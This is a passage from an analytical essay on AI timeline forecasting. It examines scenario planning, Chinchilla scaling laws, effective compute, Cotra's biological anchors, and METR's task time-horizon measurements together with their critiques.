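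Later in the review, they warn against treating such indicators as trip wires that set off a fixed response. AI has already passed professional exams and saturated difficult benchmarks, but no single milestone changed policy much. The two pieces of advice are compatible if the indicators only prompt people to reassess and decide what to do. But officials who ignored the earlier milestones could reassess after the next one and still not act.

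Sarma and colleagues think different policies should respond to different evidence. In their view, governments should act on a dangerous capability once it exists, even if nobody is selling it yet. Governments can wait for signs in the labor market before helping displaced workers, though they would have to build the programs beforehand. Support for research and training shouldn't depend on timelines.

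They prioritize investments they consider worthwhile whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050, such as technical expertise in government and the ability to test AI systems. But they admit that many of these preparations might not be ready in time under the shortest credible timelines. The investments are therefore not robust in every scenario, and how much this matters depends on how likely those timelines are.

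### Do planners still need probabilities?

Convergence Analysis, a research group that advocates scenario planning for AI, concedes that planners have to judge which scenarios are more likely. Most strategies will work in some scenarios and fail in others, and planners with a limited budget can't prepare fully for all of them.

Scenario writers also judge probabilities earlier, when they choose which futures to write about. Convergence Analysis describes a study by Kilian and colleagues, who listed 14 factors that could combine in 15,116,544 ways. They used expert forecasts to reduce these to four scenarios, which can be no more accurate than those forecasts. Calling a future implausible also means giving it a low probability, and the Centre for Future Generations relied partly on its staff's sense of what was plausible.

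The best reply is that rough probabilities are often enough. If p is the chance that AI comes soon in the example above, the average costs in billions of dollars are 100p for waiting, 8 + 27p for the staged plan and 30 − 10p for the crash program. The staged plan is cheapest for any p between about 11% and 59%. Officials who can't agree whether the chance is 20% or 50% can still agree on the staged plan, though someone who puts it at 2% should prefer to wait. Lempert and his co-authors similarly leave the odds until late in the analysis, when they ask what bet people would be making if they ignored the futures in which their plan fails.

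This makes the forecaster's job much easier, but the thresholds depend on the costs, which are also uncertain. If being caught unprepared would cost $1 trillion instead of $100 billion, the staged plan would beat waiting at any probability above 0.8%. Sarma and colleagues point out that appeals to catastrophe can justify almost any amount of precaution. Preparing too much also does harm, through rules that favor large companies over small ones and research that never gets done, and this harm is harder to see.

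### The scenario people remember

Planners also have to consider the whole set of scenarios, and a vivid one can distract them from the rest. In Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, a causal story made an event seem more likely, so planners may give the most dramatic scenario more weight than it deserves, regardless of its stated likelihood.

Managers at Shell were used to expansion, and many kept planning for it at the expense of the other scenarios. Wack thought a set of scenarios should include one without surprises, because managers would reject the set if every scenario seemed alien. His team later added "phantom" scenarios, in which the crisis came 5 or 15 years late, to measure how much Shell would regret having prepared for it too early.

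Writing each scenario with similar care partly solves the problem, and the Centre for Future Generations does this by giving every opening two endings. Computer-generated scenarios avoid the problem because no single one stands out, but they are harder to imagine. Lempert and his co-authors themselves call narratives unmatched at helping people picture a future different from the present. It is unclear whether readers of ten endings consider each one seriously, and Shell's experience with six scenarios suggests they may not.

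### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast can also affect whether it comes true. Moore's law began as an observation about progress in computer chips, and the industry then built its plans around it. Gordon Moore, whom Sarma and colleagues quote, called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every company knew it would fall behind if it didn't keep up with the law.

A forecast of early AGI could work the same way, by attracting money and talent or by convincing governments that they are in a race. It could also frighten governments into slowing AI down, in which case the forecast would look wrong because people had believed it. Both effects are plausible, but Sarma and colleagues give no example of an AI forecast that caused a race or a slowdown. Warnings can also have very little effect. Shell warned the governments of the main oil-consuming countries of a coming crisis,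 and its planners concluded from the discussions that those governments would react only after it happened.

Forecasters can deal with this by stating what they assume people will do. The AI Futures Project's November 2026 forecast, for example, applies only if nobody deliberately slows AI down. Sarma and colleagues want forecasters to go further and estimate how timelines would change under different investment or diplomatic choices. But such forecasts are harder to grade, because a forecaster can always argue that the condition wasn't met.

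Planning scenarios can also be self-fulfilling, even though they are not predictions. A government that repeatedly rehearses an arms race may start preparing for one.

### Who makes the forecasts

If forecasts attract investment, AI companies have an interest in which forecasts people believe. Sarma and colleagues note that the companies investing most in AI often make the boldest claims about how soon it will arrive. The spending and the claims can reinforce each other, so neither independently confirms the other.

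They therefore want forecasting institutions to be independent of the organizations whose futures they predict. They also want outsiders to replicate influential models, attack their assumptions and build rival ones, as climate scientists do. The same concern applies to the benchmarks forecasters use. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who contributed to it learned this only on the day OpenAI announced a new model's results.

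Forecasters who are independent of AI companies can still influence one another. The Centre for Future Generations excluded experts with direct ties to industry, but it consulted Kokotajlo, Lifland and Davidson, among others, and used *AI 2027*'s estimates of available compute as an upper bound for its own. Kokotajlo and Cotra also gave feedback on the RAND review, as did Arvind Narayanan, who is more skeptical. Agreement among these works is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among forecasts made independently would be.

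The RAND review has an independence problem of its own, because language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic drafted most of it. The human authors disclose this and say they corrected citations that the models had invented. They saw no sign that the models' errors biased the analysis in one direction, but acknowledged that different models might share blind spots. An argument that all the models left out would be much harder for readers to notice than an invented citation, which they can check.

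Outsiders depend most on the companies for evidence of whether AI is automating AI research, one of the review's triggers for reassessment. The companies hold the most informative records, such as how many experiments AI agents run and how much of the code they write. Sarma and colleagues ask the companies to start tracking these in a standard form that they could later share with regulators, but expect them to be reluctant to do so alone.

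## Extrapolating from training compute to general capability

Outsiders can estimate how much compute a company uses to train its models, though they can't see how many experiments AI agents run inside the company. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Trends in AI* (2026) that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or roughly 10,000-fold in total. Forecasters who extrapolate from scale expect this growth to lead eventually to general intelligence.

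Forecasters have good reasons to start with compute. It is a physical quantity with a price, so anyone can check a projection against chip sales and data center construction. A count of calculations also means the same thing in 2012 and in 2026, while Sarma and colleagues point out that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. Scaling laws relate compute to how well a model predicts text. And the people who bet in 2020 that much larger models would be much more capable were right.

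### A formula for prediction error

A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text, and its loss measures how badly it does this. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models at DeepMind and fitted this formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), and D is the number of tokens the model trains on. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because text isn't perfectly predictable. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from its limited training data. A and B scale these two terms, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow.

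The team got some of the constants wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, read 240 data points off a chart in the paper, refitted the formula and got different values:

| Constant | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| A | 406 | 482 |
| B | 411 | 2,085 |
| α | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| β | 0.28 | 0.37 |

The original fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding the published values made the fit worse. The original constants implied that a large model should train on about 70 tokens per parameter, while the corrected ones imply about 20, which agrees with two other methods in the original paper. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) reports that this ratio hardly changes even if some of the model sizes were off by 15%. So the form of the law has held up well, but extrapolating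 far with the 2022 constants would have produced wrong forecasts.

With the corrected constants, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens of text has a loss of about 1.817 + 0.082 + 0.075 = 1.974. Training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, so making both the model and its data ten times larger takes 100 times as much compute. The loss then falls to 1.817 + 0.037 + 0.032 = 1.886. The avoidable part of the loss, which is the amount above 1.817, shrinks by more than half, and another hundredfold increase in compute would more than halve it again. This decline is very regular, but the formula doesn't predict what a model with a loss of 1.886 can do that a model with a loss of 1.974 can't.

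Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the formula to models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, trained on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They used their results to plan Chinchilla, a model of the size in the example above. It had the same compute budget as DeepMind's earlier Gopher but a quarter of the parameters and over four times the data, and it did better on a large range of tests. That budget was almost 200 times the largest in their fixed-budget experiments, so planning Chinchilla required a large extrapolation, which succeeded. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ calculations, almost 900 times Chinchilla's budget. Hoffmann and colleagues also noticed a slight curve in their data, so projections from their smallest models differed from projections from their largest.

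### Effective compute

A company that switches to a method needing a third as much compute triples its effective compute with the same hardware. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that effective compute grows about tenfold a year. It multiplies 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for more spending on hardware and 3 for better algorithms, then rounds the product, 11.25, down to 10. Replacing the two hardware factors with Epoch AI's figure of fivefold annual growth in training compute would give 15.

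The estimate for algorithmic progress is by far the weakest of these numbers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts efficiency gains at two to six times a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares individual models that reached the same capability with different amounts of compute, and estimates that the compute needed falls by a factor of 2 to 400 a year. The best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* is ten times a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. Multiplying that interval by five for training compute gives growth in effective compute of 10 to 250 times a year, so tenfold growth in effective compute is a cautious estimate.

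Multiplying the factors also may not be valid, because gains in efficiency may depend on compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of its estimated efficiency gains, on a logarithmic scale, to changes that help more at larger scale. One was the switch from the LSTM, an older kind of network, to the transformer, which in one comparison was 6 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ calculations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If most progress is like this, efficiency has improved quickly because compute has grown quickly, and its improvement would slow if compute growth did. But the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ calculations, and the estimate extrapolates to 10²³. The experiments also leave out improvements in training data, which Epoch AI's newsletter suggests are responsible for most of the gains.

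### Biological anchors

A forecaster who knows how fast effective compute is growing still needs to know how much is enough. Cotra's 2020 report took the answer from biology. Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, summarizes the method, which goes roughly like this:

1. Estimate how much computation a human brain does. Assume that a transformative model would need about ten times as much, in case artificial networks are less efficient than brains.
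2. Estimate how much training a model of that size needs. This depends on how many attempts it must learn from and how long each attempt takes. A million tries at an hour-long task cost far more than a million tries at a one-second task.
3. Project how much compute the largest training run could afford each year, given cheaper chips, better algorithms and budgets that eventually pass $1 trillion.
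4. Find the year in which the affordable amount reaches the required amount.

Cotra did this with probability distributions instead of single numbers, and combined several anchors. One anchor was based on all the computation animals have done over evolution, rather than on the brain. According to Karnofsky, training a brain-sized model on tasks lasting days or months would have cost about a million trillion dollars in 2021, far more than all the wealth in the world. The forecast therefore depended on decades of growth.

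The report gave transformative AI about a 15% chance of arriving by 2036, with a median of about 2050. Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) raised the chance by 2036 to 35% and moved the median to 2040. The largest change was a lower target. Cotra had been imagining AI that could do almost everything a remote worker does, especially in science, but she now thought that automating most AI research would be enough, since the resulting systems could then help automate the rest. She also thought AI research needed less training on long tasks, which further lowered the estimated compute requirement. And she had underestimated, by a factor of almost ten, how much compute a dollar bought in 2020.

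Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares the inputs to Cotra's Bio Anchors report with later data from Epoch AI, collected by John Crox. Cotra was close on spending and the price of compute, so she more or less foresaw the boom in data centers. Her worst assumption was that algorithms would become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, when the later figure is 3. Effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the projected 3.6-fold.

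Cotra had written that, of the four main parts of her model, "I have spent the least time thinking about algorithmic progress." Her main source was a study of image classifiers, which found that the compute needed to match a 2012 model had halved every 16 months. She lengthened the halving time to about two and a half years because she thought a transformative task would be harder to optimize for than a narrow benchmark. This adjustment was reasonable but made her estimate less accurate. Even the unadjusted figure would have meant that algorithmic efficiency grew only 1.7 times a year, so most of the error came from her choice of evidence. Frontier language models had far more room for improvement than an old image benchmark.

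Astral Codex Ten puts the gap that effective compute had to close at about twelve orders of magnitude. This takes about 22 years at 3.6-fold annual growth and about 12 years at 10.7-fold. That roughly matches the shift in the AGI date from 2043 to 2030 when Crox put the new numbers into Davidson's 2023 version of the model, which also allows for AI speeding up research.

There is not yet enough evidence to tell whether the brain was a good anchor and only the growth rate was wrong. Astral Codex Ten leans towards this view, though it allows that the anchors may just have been lucky. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* objects that estimating how much compute AGI needs is the hard part, and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. The corrected model gives a date that many forecasters now find plausible for other reasons, but the anchor will have passed a test only if AGI arrives at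 about the predicted level of effective compute.

In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky also defended the method as a way to set limits on the date. Here too the early limit may have been badly placed, since the report gave less than a 10% chance to timelines as short as today's typical median forecast. Marius Hobbhahn, who later founded the AI safety organization Apollo Research, had argued that the model was overconfident because it treated the rate of algorithmic progress as a single known number, a criticism that has held up very well.

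### How much error can the date absorb?

Effective compute grows exponentially and very fast, so even a large error in the estimated compute requirement changes the forecast date relatively little. At tenfold growth a year, underestimating the requirement by a factor of 1,000 makes the forecast only three years too early. Moving the date by a decade would take an error of a factor of ten billion.

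The benefit depends on the growth rate. At the 3.6-fold annual growth Cotra expected, the thousandfold error shifts the forecast by more than five years. A day is 86,400 times as long as a second, and compute would take about nine years to grow by that factor at the same rate. The choice between short and long training tasks therefore seems to matter more than Astral Codex Ten suggests in arguing that it is nearly irrelevant on a scale of twelve orders of magnitude.

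Forecasts of a trend also get worse with distance. J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond (2016), in *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?*, studied 53 technologies and tested how well past trends would have predicted later costs. They treated each technology as having a steady exponential trend plus random shocks that accumulate. In the simplest version of their model, the typical error (on a logarithmic scale) of a forecast τ years ahead, based on m years of data, is proportional to

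√(τ + τ²/m).

The first term comes from shocks during the forecast period, and the second comes from misjudging the trend itself. The second dominates in long forecasts. With six years of data, the typical error is about 3 times as large six years ahead as one year ahead, and 10 times as large 24 years ahead. Cotra projected three decades ahead and misjudged the trend. Someone in 2026 who expects AGI in 2030 projects only four years ahead, so the extrapolation itself deserves more trust than hers did.

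All this assumes that some amount of compute would be enough. Cotra gave an 80% chance that scaling up the methods of 2020, with a large but not astronomical amount of compute, would produce a transformative model. The other 20% isn't assigned to any amount of compute. Karnofsky explains that developers must also find a way to give the model a huge number of tries at the relevant task, which could be prohibitively difficult. Marcus's objection about tasks that a computer can't check is similar. If that is the obstacle, the three-year allowance for misjudging the compute requirement by a factor of 1,000 doesn't cover it.

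Stating the requirement for powerful AI in compute is awkward, because the same scaling result can move the forecast in either direction. Hoffmann and colleagues found a more efficient way to allocate training compute, which should bring powerful AI closer. But Cotra's method fixes the size of the model by comparison with the brain, and the new scaling law prescribes more data for a model of that size, so applying it raises the compute requirement and makes the forecast later. A forecaster who fixed a target loss instead would move the date earlier.

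*XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* reports that participants in a forecasting tournament expected transformative AI later than Cotra's model does when it uses their estimates for some of its inputs. They may have doubted that compute would suffice, or never worked out what their estimates implied. More recent modelers no longer base the compute requirement on the brain. Lifland and colleagues explain that the first version of the AI Futures Project's current model used time horizons to set the effective compute required for an Automated Coder.

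### From lower loss to new abilities

Abilities may not improve smoothly even where loss falls smoothly. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Jason Wei and colleagues (2022) collected tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. A forecaster who had only the small models' scores would have seen no improvement with size and predicted none for larger models.

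Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring often creates the jump. Suppose a model must produce a ten-token answer and gets credit only if every token is right. If its accuracy per token rises from 50% to 80% to 95%, and errors are independent, its score rises from 0.1% to 11% to 60%. A test that gave partial credit would have shown the underlying skill improving steadily.

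This removes some of the mystery but helps forecasters less than one might hope, because most of them want to know when AI will complete whole projects, and a single fatal bug can stop a program from running. To convert steady progress on single steps into a date, they would need to know how many steps a project has and whether the model can recover from its mistakes. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) concludes from later work that carefully chosen metrics make progress less irregular but don't remove every jump.

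Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had measured both loss and task performance. Performance improved predictably as loss fell on 18 of the tasks (39%). On the other 28, it got worse with scale, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, was very noisy or showed no trend.

Small differences in method also affected the results. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, the scores of one research team's models followed a clean curve while those of another team's models rose and fell, although both teams used some of the same training data. In another comparison, measuring loss on code instead of web text reversed which of two training datasets looked better.

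Lourie and colleagues drew on only two earlier projects, and some of the disorder came from looking at too narrow a range of losses. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the trend was invisible in one project but clearer in the other, whose models covered a wider range. An average over many tasks, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, should also be smoother than any one task, so the 39% doesn't mean that AI progress as a whole is unpredictable. But it does mean that forecasters can't use a scaling law for loss alone to predict when a particular ability, such as automated AI research, will appear.

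Encouragingly, models trained on the same data tend to have the same abilities when they have the same loss, even if they differ in size or design. *Small-Scale Experiments* calls this remarkable. But AI companies keep changing the data by filtering it, generating more of it with other models and tailoring it to the tasks they care about. If better data is also behind most of the recent efficiency gains, as Epoch AI's newsletter suggests, then loss predicts abilities most reliably under conditions that frontier companies don't maintain.

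### Can the inputs keep growing?

Higher spending accounts for roughly three quarters of the growth in training compute, measured on a logarithmic scale. According to Epoch AI, training costs rise about 3.5-fold a year and AI chip performance per dollar rises 1.49-fold, which together produce the fivefold annual growth in compute.

The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 but has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Training runs can grow faster than this for a while by using a larger share of the world's chips. But if runs grow fivefold a year and supply grows 2.5-fold, that share doubles every year, so a share of 5% would reach 80% in four years.

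According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, the top companies still have room to grow by expanding their share of compute, but they may take a much larger share within a few years, after which their growth would depend on total production. Spending on AI infrastructure is approaching $1 trillion a year. If chips keep improving at the current rate, maintaining 2.5-fold annual growth in supply would require spending to rise by about 70% a year, to around $8 trillion in 2030, roughly a quarter of what the American economy now produces in a year. Epoch AI's dashboard still says the main trends seem set to continue through 2030, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that fivefold annual growth until then would allow training runs about 3,000 times larger. Growth at that pace looks optimistic given how supply has grown since 2024.

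Power and construction also limit growth, but they make the next two years easier to forecast. A gigawatt data center, which uses about as much electricity as a million American homes, takes about two years to build, so companies have already started on much of the capacity they will use in 2028. The largest known site, in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, and Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028. At that rate, the computing power of the largest site would slightly more than double each year. Training compute could grow faster than that if companies train on several sites at once, or for longer.

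Data is harder to project. Hoffmann and colleagues estimate that a model with 10 trillion parameters should train on about 292 trillion tokens, about 200 times as many as Chinchilla used. Training it would take only about 35 times as much compute as Grok 4, an increase that would take a little over two years at the recent growth rate. Companies can supplement their data with synthetic text and filter it carefully, but the formula treats every token as equally useful, so it can't be used to predict how well this will work.

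Companies also increasingly use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. According to Epoch AI's newsletter, there isn't enough public data on the compute used after the initial training on text to estimate a trend. This gap is serious because models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Such progress supports the view that AGI will arrive soon, but it makes training compute a worse guide to the date. Cotra's concern about long tasks also applies, since a model that must work for a day before getting a score learns much less per dollar than one that gets a score in a minute.

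A slowdown in these inputs would delay the forecast date and also make it more sensitive to error. If budgets stopped growing and algorithms stopped improving, cheaper chips alone would multiply effective compute by only about 1.5 each year. A thousandfold error, which shifts the date by three years when effective compute grows tenfold a year, would then shift it by about 17 years.

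## Extrapolating from the length of tasks AI can complete

Many forecasters now extrapolate from what models can do rather than from the compute used to train them. Ordinary benchmark scores are hard to use for this because they can't rise above 100%, and it's unclear what an increase from 60% to 80% means for a programmer's job. METR's time horizons express ability in hours of human work, a familiar unit with no upper limit.

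### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a few seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes about nine minutes, and the longest tasks take more than a working day. Software scores every task automatically. The measurement has four steps:

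1. Skilled professionals attempt the tasks while METR times them. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times.
2. An AI model attempts each task about eight times, with the same tools the people had.
3. The researchers fit a logistic curve that relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of task length.
4. They read off the length at which the curve crosses 50%, which is the model's 50% time horizon. They find the 80% horizon in the same way.

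The curve has the form

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of success on a task of length t, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the original paper, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes, which implies a β of about 1. The curve therefore gives it a 20% chance on a four-hour task.

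METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that AI is usually several times faster than people at the tasks it completes, so a one-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for an hour. The tasks are also single pieces of work that can't easily be split up, so solving 1,000 one-hour math problems doesn't count as a 1,000-hour task.

On METR's tasks, the time a task takes humans is a good predictor of how difficult it is for AI. The logarithm of that time accounts for about 80% of the variation in average success rates. Human time may be a worse predictor on other kinds of tasks. When OpenAI tested models on paid freelance programming jobs, the models' success had no correlation with a job's price, which should roughly reflect the hours involved. METR (2026), a note on the method's limitations, mentions this result, but its author doesn't know the reason for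 it.

### The doubling time

GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of about two seconds. Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date and found that the horizon had doubled every 212 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days. The revised version of the paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), added OpenAI's o3, which had a horizon of 110 minutes, and put the doubling time at 207 days. o3 was clearly above the long-run trend, so growth might already have been speeding up.

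In January 2026, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53 others. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) compares the results from the old and new sets:

| | Original tasks | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of 8 hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Doubling time since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Doubling time since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

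The long-run figures agree partly because METR reused its old estimates for the three earliest models. The new tasks lowered the estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the recent trend steeper. So the measured doubling time since 2023 fell by a fifth mainly because METR changed its tasks. METR considers the new set an improvement but admits it has no rigid rule for choosing tasks.

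The new set also soon became too easy for the best models. By May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Small choices in the analysis also affect the results more because there are so few tasks left that the best models can't do. METR (2026) reports that correcting one statistical mistake cut recent models' estimated horizons by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on older models.

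METR therefore built a harder set of tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that public models reach horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. Models did much worse on tasks that depend on judgment, which METR also tried. Most of the human completion times in the new set are estimates rather than measurements, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026).

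### From 27 hours to a year of work

Suppose a forecaster wants to know when AI will have a 50% horizon of 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work. The target is 74 times longer than 27 hours, which is

log₂(2,000 / 27) ≈ 6.2 doublings.

At 3.6 months per doubling, the horizon would reach a work-year in about 22 months, around September 2028. At the original seven months per doubling, it would take about 43 months, until the middle of 2030.

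An error in today's horizon, like an error in the target, has little effect on the forecast date. If the true horizon is 2.3 times shorter than 27 hours, reaching the target takes another 1.2 doublings, which adds about four months at the recent pace. Even very noisy measurements can therefore be useful. The horizon of the model that surprised Cotra in early 2026 had a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, but at 3.6 months per doubling, a horizon takes only about 13 months to grow from the bottom of that range to the top.

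An error in the doubling time matters much more, because it applies to every doubling. Assuming a doubling time of seven months instead of 3.6 delays the forecast date for a work-year horizon by 21 months. Kwa and colleagues made the same point in 2025, when they forecast growth from a 39-minute horizon to one month (167 working hours). Halving the starting horizon delayed their forecast by 0.6 years, while a doubling time twice as long delayed it by 4.8 years.

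To overturn the forecast, a critic therefore has to show that the trend is wrong or will change, not just that METR measured individual horizons badly.

It also isn't clear how anyone would confirm a 2,000-hour horizon. Timing three people on a single task of that length would take three person-years. Long projects usually involve colleagues, and METR has no tasks in which a person gives the AI feedback during the work. METR writes in its note on limitations that there is no right answer to whether an AI with a three-year horizon could do a three-year project alone or would need a manager's usual guidance.

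### How good are the human times?

Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's data on how long tasks take humans is so poor that the chart supports no meaningful conclusions. METR recruited its testers mainly through its employees' professional networks, and the original paper had only about three successful attempts at each of the longer tasks. METR also paid testers $50 to $100 an hour, plus bonuses. Witkin points out that only the fastest person on each task got the speed bonus, so most people would have earned more by working slowly.

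The testers also lacked context. METR staff watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that, on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. On problems from METR's own code, the people who maintained that code were 5 to 18 times faster than contractors.

All of this suggests that METR's task lengths and horizons are too long. But METR also ignores failed attempts, which has the opposite effect. If someone gives up after six hours, the task probably takes more than six hours, but the attempt doesn't count toward its length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis posted to the forum LessWrong on November 29, found that taking failures into account raises horizons by 28% to 47%. Nobody has measured how much the hourly pay slowed people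 down, so it is hard to know which effect is larger.

METR responds to the comparison with maintainers by saying that the horizon describes the work of a capable newcomer, such as a freelancer or a new hire. AI did about as well on problems from METR's own code as the contractors' times would predict, though METR tried only five. This is a reasonable defense of the measurement, but a forecast of when AI could replace an experienced engineer has to allow for the gap between newcomers and maintainers. A factor of 5 to 18 is 2.3 to 4.2 doublings, which adds 8 to 15 months at the recent pace and 16 to 29 months at the older one.

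Witkin also thinks METR should have given more prominence to its results on less tidy tasks. Kwa and colleagues scored each of their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the task involves a novel situation or real-time coordination. No model succeeded more than 30% of the time on the messier half of the tasks. However, models improved at about the same rate in both halves. Between January 2023 and May 2025, success on tasks of under an hour rose by 40 percentage points in each half.

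This suggests that messiness lowers the horizon without slowing its growth, at least over the narrow range METR tested. The average messiness score was 3.2 out of 16 and no task scored above 8, whereas Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. The company figures Naam collected suggest that the gap on real work is much larger and growing.

### Errors that would change the trend

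Readers of Witkin's first version replied that errors in the human completion times don't matter much if they are uniform. If every task is rated five times too long, every horizon is five times too long and the doubling time stays the same. Witkin answers that the errors probably aren't uniform. Very short tasks take almost anyone about the same time, but an expert might finish a long task far sooner than a contractor who has to learn the subject first. Correcting this would reduce the time estimates most for long tasks, so progress would be slower than it looks.

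ErnestScribbler tested several versions of this worry by including the uncertainty in human times throughout the analysis. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Individual horizons were less certain, since a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. Witkin had expected the uncertainty in human times to be enormous, but including it widened the horizons' confidence intervals by only 14%.

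ErnestScribbler couldn't test one bias without more data from METR. If METR gave the harder tasks to its stronger testers, those tasks would look shorter than they would be for an average professional. Correcting for this would lengthen the time estimates for the harder tasks, so the true doubling time would be shorter than METR's. This is the opposite of Witkin's concern, and both could be true to some extent.

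Even a large error of this kind would change the estimated doubling time fairly little. METR's original tasks differ in length by a factor of about 10,000, or 13.3 doublings. Suppose the shortest tasks have the right length, the longest are rated five times too long, and the error grows steadily in between. The true range is then a factor of 2,000, or 11 doublings. The same period of progress would contain fewer doublings, so a seven-month doubling time should really be about 8.5 months.

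The recent trend is more vulnerable to this error because it covers a smaller range of horizons. If the same fivefold error built up while horizons grew a hundredfold, the true growth would be only twentyfold, and the doubling time would be about 5.5 months rather than 3.6. The forecast time until AI can complete work-year tasks would rise from 22 months to 34, or somewhat more if the starting horizon is also overestimated.

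Something like this has already happened with SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from public software projects. Annotators rated each problem's difficulty by estimating how long an engineer familiar with the code would need. Kwa and colleagues used these ratings to calculate a doubling time of about 70 days, compared with 143 days for models from the same period on their own tasks. They found that, compared with the times contractors took, the annotators had underestimated the easiest problems more than the harder ones. This made the weaker models' horizons too short and made growth look too fast.

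METR's task times are least reliable for its longest tasks. In version 1.1, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of at least eight hours, and used estimates for the rest. A consistent error in these estimates could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025, a point that METR's note on limitations credits to a colleague, Tom Cunningham. The same worry applies to the November 2026 tasks. So the evidence for a long-run doubling time of around seven months seems strong, but it is weaker for the recent doubling time of 3.6 months. Even so, the error would have to be very large for the recent pace to be as slow as the old one.

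Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped METR's assumption that a task's difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes humans, and their model predicted held-out results better. They found that 2-minute tasks are almost as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

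This may explain some of the acceleration since 2024, when the best models were passing through this range, but not why horizons were still doubling quickly once they reached many hours. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth. METR's method doesn't assume this growth, because it estimates a model's horizon without using release dates.

Memorized answers could also distort the trend. About a third of the tasks in HCAST, the collection that supplied most of METR's longer tasks, have solutions on the internet. Witkin matched 35 of the 46 groups of HCAST tasks in METR's set and found public solutions for 11 groups. For another 10, the tasks were public but the solutions were not. If newer models have memorized more of these solutions, part of their measured improvement doesn't reflect greater ability. Models did roughly as well as expected on the five problems from METR's own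 code, which were not public, but five problems are too few to rule out an effect from memorization.

AI companies may be able to raise their scores on METR's tasks without having the answers. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR's original set had only 14 tasks of about 1.5 to 3.5 hours, mostly on cybersecurity and machine learning, and that a company could easily train its models on similar problems. These models would have real skills, but they would be unusually good at the kind of work METR measures.

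### Other kinds of work, and the next few years

METR applied its method to several kinds of task outside software and found similar exponential growth with very different starting points. Horizons in mathematics were close to those in software, while horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models processed images poorly. At 3.6 months per doubling, that gap equals 19 to 24 months of progress.

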